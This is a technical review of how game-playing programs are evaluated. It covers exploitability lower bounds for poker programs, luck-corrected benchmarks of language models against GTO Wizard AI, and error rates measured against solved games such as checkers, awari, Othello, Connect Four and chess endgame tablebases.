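Slumbot narrowly beat Act1 in the 2016 competition. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepStack* that the two were within 20 mbb/g of each other head to head, a statistically insignificant difference, but Act1 was 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable as measured by LBR.

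The gap between Slumbot's and Act1's losses to LBR depends heavily on the setting. Slumbot loses 1,423 mbb/g more than Act1 when LBR can make pot-sized and all-in bets, and 461 more when LBR can use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. Comparing each program's largest loss gives a gap of 718. If LBR can use all 56 sizes from the first round, Act1 instead loses over three times as much as Slumbot.

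Lower bounds also can't show which program is closer to optimal play. Slumbot's exploitability is at least about 4,020 mbb/g and Act1's is at least about 3,302, but a better attacker might win much more from Act1. The bounds do show that two programs can play each other almost evenly while both are thousands of mbb/g from optimal. The margin in a match between Slumbot and Act1 was less than 1% of either program's known exploitability.

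### DeepStack

DeepStack, which beat professional players in late 2016, doesn't store a strategy for the whole game. Each time it acts, it solves a smaller game that starts from the actual cards and bets, plays one action from the solution, and discards the rest. Between turns it keeps only the probabilities of its own possible hands and, for each hand the opponent might have, an upper limit on what that hand should be able to win. The opponent's bets don't change either list, so DeepStack never has to translate them. In the first two rounds, the smaller game stops at the end of the current round, and neural networks estimate what each hand is worth from there.

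Moravčík and colleagues prove an upper bound on the exploitability of this method:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε limits the error in the networks' estimates, T is the number of solving iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. LBR can't provide an upper bound like this, but the bound doesn't cover the program that played the professionals. To act within seconds, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its smaller games, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds when it does.

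They therefore turned to LBR, which lost in all four settings they tried:

| LBR's options | LBR's result against DeepStack (mbb/g) |
|---|---:|
| Fold or call only | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes in the second round | −602 ± 214 |

The last setting targets the round in which DeepStack depends most on its networks. Changing the bet sizes that DeepStack itself considered made no clear difference, and LBR lost about 400 to 480 mbb/g each time.

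The summary table in *DeepStack* lists the program's LBR result as 0, compared with 4,675 for Hyperborean and 750 for always folding. According to a footnote, the 0 means that LBR found no positive lower bound. Every strategy has an exploitability of at least zero, so this result adds no information about how far the program is from optimal play, and it does not show that the program's exploitability is zero.

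LBR's failure to beat DeepStack means that DeepStack very probably lacks the large, simple flaws shared by the abstraction-based programs, all of which, including Full Cards, had lost more than 2,400 mbb/g to attacks with 56 bet sizes. The size of LBR's losses doesn't show how exploitable DeepStack is beyond that. With pot-sized and all-in bets, LBR lost about as much to Full Cards as to DeepStack, though Full Cards played with shorter stacks, and Full Cards is exploitable for at least 2,403 mbb/g. Part of what LBR loses comes from its own bad bets, which any competent opponent can profit from. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

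### Libratus, Pluribus, ReBeL and OpenHoldem

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four no-limit specialists in January 2017. Like DeepStack, it computes a new strategy for the later part of each hand during play, but it plays the early part from an abstraction. The win shows that four experts could not find and exploit its weaknesses during the match, but it does not set an upper limit on how much a best response would win.

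Pluribus extended the same techniques to six players, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result. Low exploitability would therefore not show that it was close to optimal play in the two-player sense, and its developers judged it by its results against professionals. ReBeL, published in 2020, combines self-play learning and search in a more general way, but for two-player games, so exploitability is a meaningful measure for it.

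Testing any of these programs with LBR requires its action probabilities for every hand it might hold. Outsiders can rarely get these because almost none of the leading no-limit programs are public, as Li, Xu and colleagues note in *OpenHoldem* (2020). They therefore built four programs for other researchers to test against, including one modelled on DeepStack and another trained purely by reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from its winnings.

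LBR lost to the reinforcement-learning program by about 336 mbb/g over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but they still credit it with low exploitability. The result doesn't support that claim, because LBR lost by more to Full Cards when LBR used only the bets in that program's abstraction. *OpenHoldem* also proposes a stronger test, in which a second network learns to beat the program being evaluated.

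### Attackers that learn

Finding a best response is a one-player problem, so a standard learning algorithm can work on it. Timbers and colleagues based their attacker on AlphaZero's design, with an extra step to handle hidden cards. At the start of each pass through the tree, the attacker randomly draws a hand for the program from the program's range, which the attacker computes with Bayes' rule, as LBR does. Over many passes, the averages in the tree reflect every hand the program might hold, and the attacker never bases an action on cards it couldn't see.

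This attacker learns how a hand is likely to continue, so it doesn't depend on LBR's assumption that the betting stops. This difference explains the mixed results when the two were compared in hold'em. LBR's assumption is exactly right for a player who always calls, but a good reply to a player who acts at random requires planning several steps ahead.

That comparison is of little use for judging no-limit programs. The paper calls the game no-limit in one place and limit in another, but the figures fit the limit game. Its table gives always calling an exploitability of 2.33 big blinds, summed over both seats. That is twice the 1.163 that Johanson and colleagues had calculated for limit hold'em. In no-limit with stacks of 200 big blinds, it would be about 50 big blinds per seat.

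In small games, where exploitability can be computed exactly, the trained attacker found most of it. Using a neural network, it found 86% of a random player's exploitability in Leduc poker and 94% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Against programs that had learned by trial and error, it found 93% and 97%, respectively. The method makes sense only where the exact calculation is infeasible, because the attacker needed 150 seconds in Leduc poker, while an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute.

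### Recent tests in Liar's Poker and Stratego

Researchers have since trained attackers for other games with hidden information. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) present Solly, a program for reduced versions of Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private set of digits, and the players take turns raising a bid on how often some digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". Once everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can raise it once or end the round. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

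In the smallest version, with two players and three digits each, Solly played 100 hands against experienced players from 1980s and 1990s Wall Street. It lost an average of 0.04 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.10, so neither side was clearly better. Dewey and colleagues then froze Solly's strategy and trained a separate network to beat it. Over 1,000 hands against this network, Solly won 44% and lost an average of 0.12 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.03. The network exposed a weakness that the human match did not, because that match was too short and perhaps also because the humans were too unfamiliar with Solly.

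Dewey and colleagues also trained attackers against two copies of Solly in a three-player game. The attacker won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. They read this as Solly becoming harder to exploit, but a falling lower bound could also mean that the attackers missed more complicated weaknesses. A network with layers four times as large did no better, which makes it unlikely that the network was too small but doesn't rule out too little training. The remaining 0.25 shows that three copies of Solly are not in equilibrium, since one of them could gain by changing its strategy.

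Stratego is hard for attackers for a different reason. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em. LBR needs a separate probability for each possibility. So does the attacker from Timbers and colleagues, who name this as a shortcoming of their method. A network that learns from wins and losses, like Solly's opponent, doesn't need these probabilities.

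Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used a human attacker in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their Stratego program, Ataraxos, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew the program would not adapt to him, had time between games to prepare, and earned extra money for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

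This was a harder test than an ordinary match, because Niemeijer could try one plan after another against an opponent that stayed the same. But he couldn't look up the program's move probabilities, and 20 games is very little practice compared with the million training steps that Solly's attacker had. The result is strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how exploitable the program is.

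## Reading win rates between poker programs

Most poker programs have no published exploitability figure, so their developers rely on match results. Since March 2026, researchers have been able to test a program against GTO Wizard AI, a no-limit hold'em program owned by GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools. ("GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play.) *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the service and its first results. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium strategy and does not adapt to its opponent. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100.

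### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action too often or too rarely when an equilibrium player would sometimes take it.

Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, only value mistakes cost anything. With both players alternating seats, the average loss is:

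loss per hand = average sum, over the player's decisions, of (value of the best action − value of the action taken)

The action values here assume that the opponent keeps playing the equilibrium strategy. If two actions are equally good against that strategy, the player can choose between them in any proportion without losing more. In rock-paper-scissors, all three actions are worth zero against an opponent who plays each equally often, so the only possible mistakes are frequency mistakes, meaning that the player chooses the actions in the wrong proportions.

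Kuhn poker shows how far the two kinds of error can diverge. It is a three-card game like the one used earlier to explain best responses, except that the second player may also bet after a check. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated exactly how much several simple players lose per hand, in chips, to an equilibrium strategy and to a best response:

| Player | Loss to equilibrium | Loss to best response |
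|---|---:|---:|
| Bets only with the queen | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Bets or calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

The player who puts in extra chips only with the king loses nothing to the equilibrium strategy, because it always folds a queen to a bet and always checks a jack, and an equilibrium player sometimes does each of these. A best response exploits this player by bluffing with every jack, while the equilibrium strategy bluffs with only a third of them. Of the seven players in that test group, the one who bets only with queens loses the most to the equilibrium strategy but is the least exploitable.

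### Removing luck with AIVAT

Win rates are hard to measure because luck dominates short matches. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, and the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a correction for luck that requires the full strategy of only one player. The GTO Wizard benchmark uses this correction, with GTO Wizard AI as the player whose strategy is known.

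AIVAT starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth. Suppose the next card helps a player with probability 1/4, and the estimate puts the player's position at +6 big blinds if it does and −2 if it doesn't. The average before the card is 0. AIVAT therefore subtracts 6 from the player's result when the good card comes and adds 2 when it doesn't:

average correction = 1/4 × (−6) + 3/4 × 2 = 0

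The correction averages zero even if the estimates of +6 and −2 are wrong, because AIVAT compares the estimated value after the card with the average of those same estimates over every possible card. Bad estimates remove less luck but do not favour either player. AIVAT applies the same correction to the known player's random choices, such as whether to bluff. It also replaces the known player's actual cards with an average over all the hands that player could have held, weighted by how likely each hand was to produce the same betting.

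One of the language models in the benchmark, GPT-5.4, finished its 5,000 hands with a profit of 29.1 bb/100. Averaging over GTO Wizard AI's possible hands reduces this to 5.5. The model had also gained 9.6 from lucky cards and 13.8 from GTO Wizard AI's random choices:

corrected result = 5.5 − 9.6 − 13.8 ≈ −17.8 bb/100 (from the unrounded figures)

Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips, by 20.9 bb/100, and its corrected result was a loss of 20.4.

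Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. Schmid measured a 68% lower standard deviation in a million games of no-limit self-play. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this is also about a tenfold reduction in hands (1/0.32² ≈ 9.8). The reduction varies with the players and the quality of the estimates. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a median 54-fold reduction in variance for 15 language-model set-ups over 71,439 hands. It also adds a stopping rule, because ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if researchers keep checking the score and stop once it looks conclusive.

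AIVAT is unbiased only if its estimates are fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this rule using 10,000 published hands from the Pluribus experiment. By fitting the estimates to the data, they made all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they made Pluribus appear to have either won or lost, each with overwhelming statistical significance. GTO Wizard calculates the corrections for its own benchmark, so users have to trust that it fixed the estimates in advance.

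### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

Provost and colleagues gave each model a text description of the hand, but no calculator or other tools, and asked for an action. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark, with and without help from a library of poker rules. The table shows luck-corrected results with one standard error.

| Player | Source | Result (bb/100) |
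|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 with rule library | PokerSkill | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with rule library | PokerSkill | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Rule library without a language model | PokerSkill | −13.2 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | PokerSkill | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −30.8 ± 2.3 |
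| Always fold | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −136.2 ± 13.1 |
| Always call | GTO Wizard Benchmark | −241.0 ± 13.4 |

GPT-5.3 had the best result in the March study, a loss of 16 ± 3 bb/100. The main results table in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* gives one standard error for some players and about two for others, so its margins are not directly comparable. With consistent margins, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to rank. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who always folds, and the improvement since then is far too large to be chance.

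Some of the remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited hands about 2% of the time. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often take actions that contradict their reasoning.

PokerSkill is designed to prevent such errors. Ordinary software classifies the situation, retrieves relevant advice from a library and limits the model to a few reasonable actions. Human experts wrote the rules using what they had learned from equilibrium solvers, but no solver runs during play. The library cut GPT-5.5's loss by more than half. Since wrong frequencies lose very little against GTO Wizard AI, most of this improvement probably comes from fewer value mistakes. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, so the language model and the library each seem to contribute something. The evidence for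 the improvement is moderate, because the gap between GPT-5.5 with and without the library is only about 2.3 standard errors.

Li, Wang and Huang also claim that their models outperform Slumbot, because Slumbot lost 19.4 bb/100 to the same opponent. They acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. The models never played Slumbot, and losing less to a third player does not guarantee winning head to head.

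### Why these losses are not exploitabilities

The always-fold player lost 64.6 bb/100 (646 mbb/g) in the benchmark, less than its exploitability of 750 mbb/g. The difference comes from the hands where it is in the big blind. A best response would raise with any cards in those hands, but GTO Wizard AI plays as if its opponent might call or raise, so it doesn't raise with all its weak hands. If GTO Wizard AI folded about 14% of its hands in the small blind and raised the rest, that would explain the whole difference.

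For other players the difference can be much larger. Slumbot lost 194 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI, but its 2016 version lost about 4,000 mbb/g to local best response. GPT-5.3's benchmark loss to GTO Wizard AI was 160 mbb/g, close to Slumbot's. Comparing that loss with Slumbot's 4,000 mbb/g would make GPT-5.3 look 25 times closer to optimal play, but the two figures come from different opponents.

GPT-5.3's loss is evidence only that its exploitability is at least roughly 160 mbb/g. Provost and colleagues expect the language models to be highly exploitable because they vary their play too little. When the small blind raises, for example, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else, so an observant opponent would know to fold to its raises. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents in this way, and nobody has measured how much an opponent that does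 could win.

The company behind GTO Wizard AI describes the program as having "close to zero exploitability", but the benchmark paper gives no measurement to support this, from either local best response or a trained attacker. The program's win over Slumbot doesn't measure exploitability. Only the company could run a local best response test, because outsiders can't see the program's action probabilities. If GTO Wizard AI does have significant weaknesses, the benchmark will also mismeasure some value mistakes, because it evaluates every action against GTO Wizard AI's strategy rather than a true equilibrium.

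### Winning more by becoming exploitable

A player who notices an opponent's frequency mistakes can earn more than an equilibrium player, but has to leave the equilibrium to do it. Suppose a player faces the 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, chooses paper outright in a fraction x of games and uses the even mix in the rest:

gain = 0.1x

exploitability = x

Each point of gain therefore exposes the player to a possible loss of ten points if the opponent switches to scissors.

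Adapting to weak opponents can win much more than playing an equilibrium strategy. Murgoci and colleagues trained a program, AlphaExploitem, to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Against eight weak players in Leduc poker, an equilibrium strategy won an average of 0.41 per hand and AlphaExploitem won 1.10. Without access to the earlier hands, AlphaExploitem won 0.54, so about half its winnings came from adapting. A best response to each player would have averaged about 1.53.

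AlphaExploitem also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it remains fundamentally sound. But an equilibrium strategy does not punish an opponent for choosing actions at the wrong frequencies, so this test does not measure how exploitable the program has become. An opponent could fake a weakness, wait for the program to adjust, and then exploit the adjustment.

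Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested this kind of trap and a way to limit the damage. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action and responds only to deviations that are statistically clear. It then computes a counter-strategy that allows for the opponent playing differently from the model. Before using this strategy, the program calculates exactly how exploitable it is and rejects it if the result is above 0.15 chips per hand. The table compares three approaches against 24 flawed Leduc players and shows gains relative to the game value.

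| Approach | Average gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to an estimated model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Counter-strategy within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The budget only slightly reduced the gain from the simple half-and-half mixture, and it cut the highest exploitability by more than 90%. Both methods earned far less than a player who knew the opponent's strategy from the start. The budget is part of the reason, but 800 hands are also often too few to confirm small deviations spread over many situations.

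Against an opponent that showed a weakness as a trap and then switched to a best response, the budgeted program lost 0.009 chips per hand, and the same program without the budget lost 1.25. Against an opponent that recalculated a best response after every change, the unbudgeted program lost 1.79 chips per hand, while the budgeted program's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips.

The trade-off also affects tournaments, where PULPO could win a bankroll event despite being one of the more exploitable entrants. In a poker tournament between AI models, such as the one Google announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a high place may likewise reflect skill at exploiting those particular opponents. Li and Huang's safeguard cannot yet limit this risk in full no-limit hold'em, because it requires computing an exact best response to every strategy before the program plays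 it.

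## Comparing champion programs with solved games

A perfect poker opponent does not exploit many of a program's mistakes. A solution is more informative in games where both players see everything, because it gives the result under perfect play for every position it covers, and a tester can check whether a move made that result worse. Checkers, awari and Othello all had strong programs before anyone announced a solution, and testers can use the solutions to check how well those programs played.

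### How checkers was solved

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. A database of all of them would need around a million terabytes even with excellent compression, and searching from the starting position without a database would have taken more than a lifetime on 2007 computers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, searching forward from the starting position and building a database backward from the end of the game.

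The team built the checkers endgame databases by retrograde analysis, working backward from the end of the game. They started with the 120 positions with only one piece, all of them wins for the side with that piece. At each later stage, a position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these rules until it can classify no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Building the databases for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996. In 2001, the team repeated that work in a month on faster computers, and they finished the ten-piece database in 2005.

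The databases contain only about one in 13 million checkers positions. But players must capture whenever they can, so pieces disappear quickly and most lines of play soon reach a position in the databases.

From the start, a manager program kept a tree of the positions that mattered to the proof and sent the most useful ones to about 50 computers. Chinook searched each position for around 15 seconds. If that search proved nothing, a second program spent 100 seconds looking for a proof, always extending the line that seemed to need the least further work. The manager also used Chinook's unproved scores to guide the search. It first treated every score above some threshold as a win and every score below the negative of that threshold as a loss, and completed the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and repeated this until the proof no longer relied on any unproved scores.

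The team proved that checkers is a draw without searching most of the game. Black moves first and can open by moving from square 9 to square 13. One of White's seven replies leads to a proven draw. For the other six, the team only had to show that Black gets at least a draw, so the opening move is worth exactly a draw. For each of Black's other first moves, they needed just one White reply that stops Black from winning. This left 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings to solve. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million in the game.

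The checkers result is a weak solution, so the value of most positions is still unknown. The researchers stored about ten million positions from the top of the proof, and their software recalculates the rest when a user asks for it. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) incorrectly reported that they had a file with full information on every legal position.

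Other researchers have independently checked parts of the computation. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that one wrong value deep in the tree would almost certainly not change the final result. This argument is weaker for a programming bug that repeats the same error in many places, so the independent checks matter more.

### What the solution shows about Chinook and Tinsley

Marion Tinsley, the human champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in their 1992 title match, then withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. The matches therefore never settled which of them was better.

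Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so anyone who loses from the normal starting position has made at least one losing move. Tournament games, however, begin with three randomly chosen moves, and one of the 19 openings in the proof is already lost for Black. If none of the games below began from a lost opening, Tinsley's three losses show that he made at least three losing moves in four decades, and Chinook's defeat in 1992 shows that it was not yet perfect.

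These are minimum counts, because a losing move doesn't affect the result if the opponent fails to exploit it. Schaeffer and colleagues give no error rate for either player. The databases could be used to grade every move in their games once ten pieces remained. Before that point, the proof covers only the positions it needed, and grading a move in any other position would require a new proof.

### Awari programs that seemed almost perfect

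Awari is strongly solved, so any recorded game can be graded from start to finish. The board has two rows of six pits, and each pit starts with four stones. A player empties one of their own pits and drops the stones one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures them. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

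*Awari is Solved* (Romein and Bal, 2002) used retrograde analysis to calculate the best achievable score for all 889 billion positions in awari. The computation took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that the game is a draw. Romein and Bal then examined the eight games that the programs Marvin and Softwari had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Observers had expected both programs to play almost perfectly.

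| | Marvin | Softwari |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct moves | 82% | 87% |
| Average loss per move (points) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Tournament score | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Some of the errors came as early as the third move, while the programs were still following their opening books. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21.

Marvin won the tournament with the lower share of correct moves. Each program made about 190 moves, so the gap of five percentage points is roughly nine moves and could easily be due to chance.

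The first game shows why a player can make a wrong move without losing. The game was level until a wrong move by Softwari gave Marvin a one-stone advantage, which Marvin lost with a wrong move of its own. Marvin then made another and fell two stones behind, but Softwari's second wrong move made the game level again. Softwari's third allowed Marvin to win 25–23. In the last game, Marvin made 13 wrong moves, one more than Softwari, and still won.

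The percentages also depend on how Romein and Bal defined a wrong move. They called a move wrong if it led to fewer captures than possible, even when it could not change the winner. In the second game, Marvin was already losing by four stones when a wrong move put it ten behind. Both programs would score better if only moves that changed the outcome (win, draw or loss) counted as wrong.

The games also stopped once 34 stones remained, because both programs had databases that let them play perfectly from there. Including those final moves would have raised both percentages without any change in the programs' opening play.

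### The claimed solution of Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The game has around 10²⁸ positions. Hiroki Takizawa claimed in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw, as experts had long expected.

Takizawa used the Othello program Edax to estimate the value of each of the nearly three million different positions possible after ten moves, when 50 squares are empty. He then selected 2,587 positions that would be enough to prove the draw if Edax's estimates for them were right. His software searched 14 moves ahead from each of these and listed the positions at that depth that needed solving. Edax then searched those positions to the end of the game. When an exact result contradicted an estimate, the software corrected the estimate and made a new list. In total, Edax solved 1.5 billion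 positions with 36 empty squares.

*Othello. Solved* (2023), posted on the blog Computational Complexity shortly after the announcement that Othello had been solved, warned that nobody had independently verified or refereed the work. Yamana (2024) gave the same warning in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article in a Japanese computing society's magazine.

The most useful outside check comes from Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a discussion thread on the TalkChess forum, one reader worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might let it miss moves. Delorme read the changed code and approved it. The change affects only the preliminary searches, which help Edax decide which moves to try first, not the final search that proves the result. Delorme did not repeat the computation, but others can, because Takizawa has published his code and data. Until someone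 does, the draw is very likely but less secure than the checkers result.

All 2,587 predictions were correct. If the positions had been a random sample, this would put the error rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence, but Takizawa chose them for the proof and gave Edax extra time on those that looked close to a draw. Edax's quick estimates with 36 squares left were sometimes wrong. These results don't establish its error rate at normal playing speed, and the paper doesn't report it.

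Match results show that fast versions of Edax make losing moves. *OLIVAW* (2021) describes a program that learned Othello through self-play and tests it against four versions of Edax. Even weak versions of OLIVAW occasionally beat the strongest of the four, which the paper rates as at least equal to the best humans. The games began from random eight-move openings that Edax had evaluated as within two discs of even. Some of those openings may be lost for one side, so a single defeat does not prove that Edax made a mistake.

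### Connect Four and the solution a tester needs

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. The game is small enough to be strongly solved, which means the result of perfect play is known from every position. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, can only draw by starting in a column next to it, and loses by starting in any of the outer four. Researchers can use this solution to check exactly every move of a program that learns the game by AlphaZero's method.

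A tester often doesn't need a strong solution. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) precisely defines the "semi-strong" grade that Takizawa had suggested earlier. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player has made only perfect moves, with a fixed rule for choosing between equally good ones. In Connect Four, this takes roughly 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong solution. Takizawa also produced a semi-strong solution for 6×6 Othello, where an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after four trillion.

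If a program plays against the perfect player in a semi-strong solution, the game stays within the positions the solution covers, so a tester can grade all the program's moves. But when two imperfect programs play each other, the game may leave those positions once both have made a mistake. Marvin and Softwari had both made mistakes by the middle of their first game, so Romein and Bal needed the strong solution to grade the rest.

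### Choosing the positions

A program's error rate can change greatly with the test positions. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the Go program KataGo on late endgames that another program can solve exactly. With the same network and 100 visits per move, KataGo scored very differently on three sets of positions:

| Test positions | Number | Correct moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Endgame puzzles from a book | 22 | 73.6% |
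| Positions from perfectly played endgames | 126 | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.7% |

The puzzles have only one or two correct moves each, while many positions in the other sets have four to ten. Perfectly played endgames also become easier as they go on, because fewer points are left to win.

A smaller KataGo network with less training scored 84% on the positions from perfectly played endgames, compared with 98.3% for the strong network. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states how much training and search the program had.

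Positions from real games show how often a program errs in typical play, but each game contributes a long sequence of them, so a few unusual games can dominate the result. Random positions avoid this problem, though some may be ones that no competent player would ever reach. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues used a random 1% of the more than 200 million positions in one chess endgame. Near-even openings, like those in the OLIVAW test, produce contested games but leave out the lopsided positions where Edax's estimates seem least reliable.

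### Counting wrong moves or lost results

Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if it changes the result that perfect play would give. A perfect opponent never makes such a mistake, so a program that makes one cannot recover the result. With a 1% chance of a mistake on each of 40 moves, a program would keep the result in only 67% of games. It would do better against an imperfect opponent, which would fail to exploit some of its mistakes.

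KataGo also did worse over whole games than on single moves. Müller's group started matches from 120 Go endgames that White wins by half a point with perfect play. The exact solver won all 120 as White against KataGo. KataGo won 109, or 90.8%, as White against the solver. This is noticeably lower than its 98.3% of correct moves on nearly the same set of positions, though the two tests may not have used the same amount of search. (Haque and colleagues give 100 visits per move for the match, and Husna and Müller give 500.)

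A program can also let a won position end in a draw without making any move that counts as wrong. The checkers databases record whether a position is won, but not how many moves the win takes, and one ten-piece position needs 279 moves, counting both sides. A player who chooses arbitrarily among moves that keep the position won could repeat positions until the game is drawn. This failure would appear in a count of lost results but not in a count of wrong moves.

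### Positions where every move is correct

In a lost position, no move can make the result worse, so even a random player scores 100%. The same is true of a drawn position where every move draws, or a checkers position with only one legal capture. If a program makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 test positions, and every move is correct in 600 of them, its error rate is 2% over the whole test but 5% over the 400 positions where a mistake is possible.

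Haque and colleagues leave out lost positions because no move there can make the result worse, but they keep won and drawn positions where every move preserves the result. Testing a random player on the same positions would show how much of a program's score comes from easy choices. On the first move of Connect Four, a random player keeps the win one time in seven, so a correct move there is stronger evidence of skill than a correct move in a position where six of the seven columns win.

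The 5% figure is better for comparing how well programs play when a mistake is possible. To predict how often a program would keep a result against a perfect opponent, a tester has to include the other 600 positions, because they are part of the game and the program cannot make a mistake in them.

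## Checking single moves for errors in chess and Go

Although chess and full-size Go remain unsolved, researchers know the exact result of many late positions in both games. They can ask a program for a move in one of these positions and check whether the move preserves the result. The exact results come from endgame tablebases in chess and from a program that solves endgames made up of separate regions in Go. In other positions, researchers usually have no exact answer, but they can still look for contradictions among a program's evaluations.

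### How chess tablebases grew to eight pieces

Chess tablebases use the same backward analysis as the checkers databases, but pawn promotion complicates the order of work. A capture leads to a position with one piece fewer, which a smaller tablebase already covers. A promotion leaves the number of pieces unchanged, so the builders first solve the endings without pawns, then those with one pawn, and so on. The chess website Lichess explains in *Op1* that considering only promotions to a queen would save a lot of work but give wrong results for some positions.

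Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces, and the compressed files take up more than 18 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. With eight pieces, there are almost a hundred times as many positions. In May 2026 the programmer behind syzygy, the most widely used free tablebases, released software that can build the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He estimated that the full set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

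Lichess already offers 63 tebibytes of the eight-piece set, covering positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result, so the builders could skip most of the other eight-piece endings. Positions with such a pair make up only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, because every game starts with eight such pairs.

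One position in the set comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that only one bishop move would draw, and the tablebase now confirms this immediately. Engines can also misjudge such positions. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an engine that rated Black as only slightly better in a position that is won for Black.

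### Leela's mistakes with three and four pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces. They kept only won and drawn positions where at least one legal move would worsen the result. They again counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, so winning slowly did not count as a mistake.

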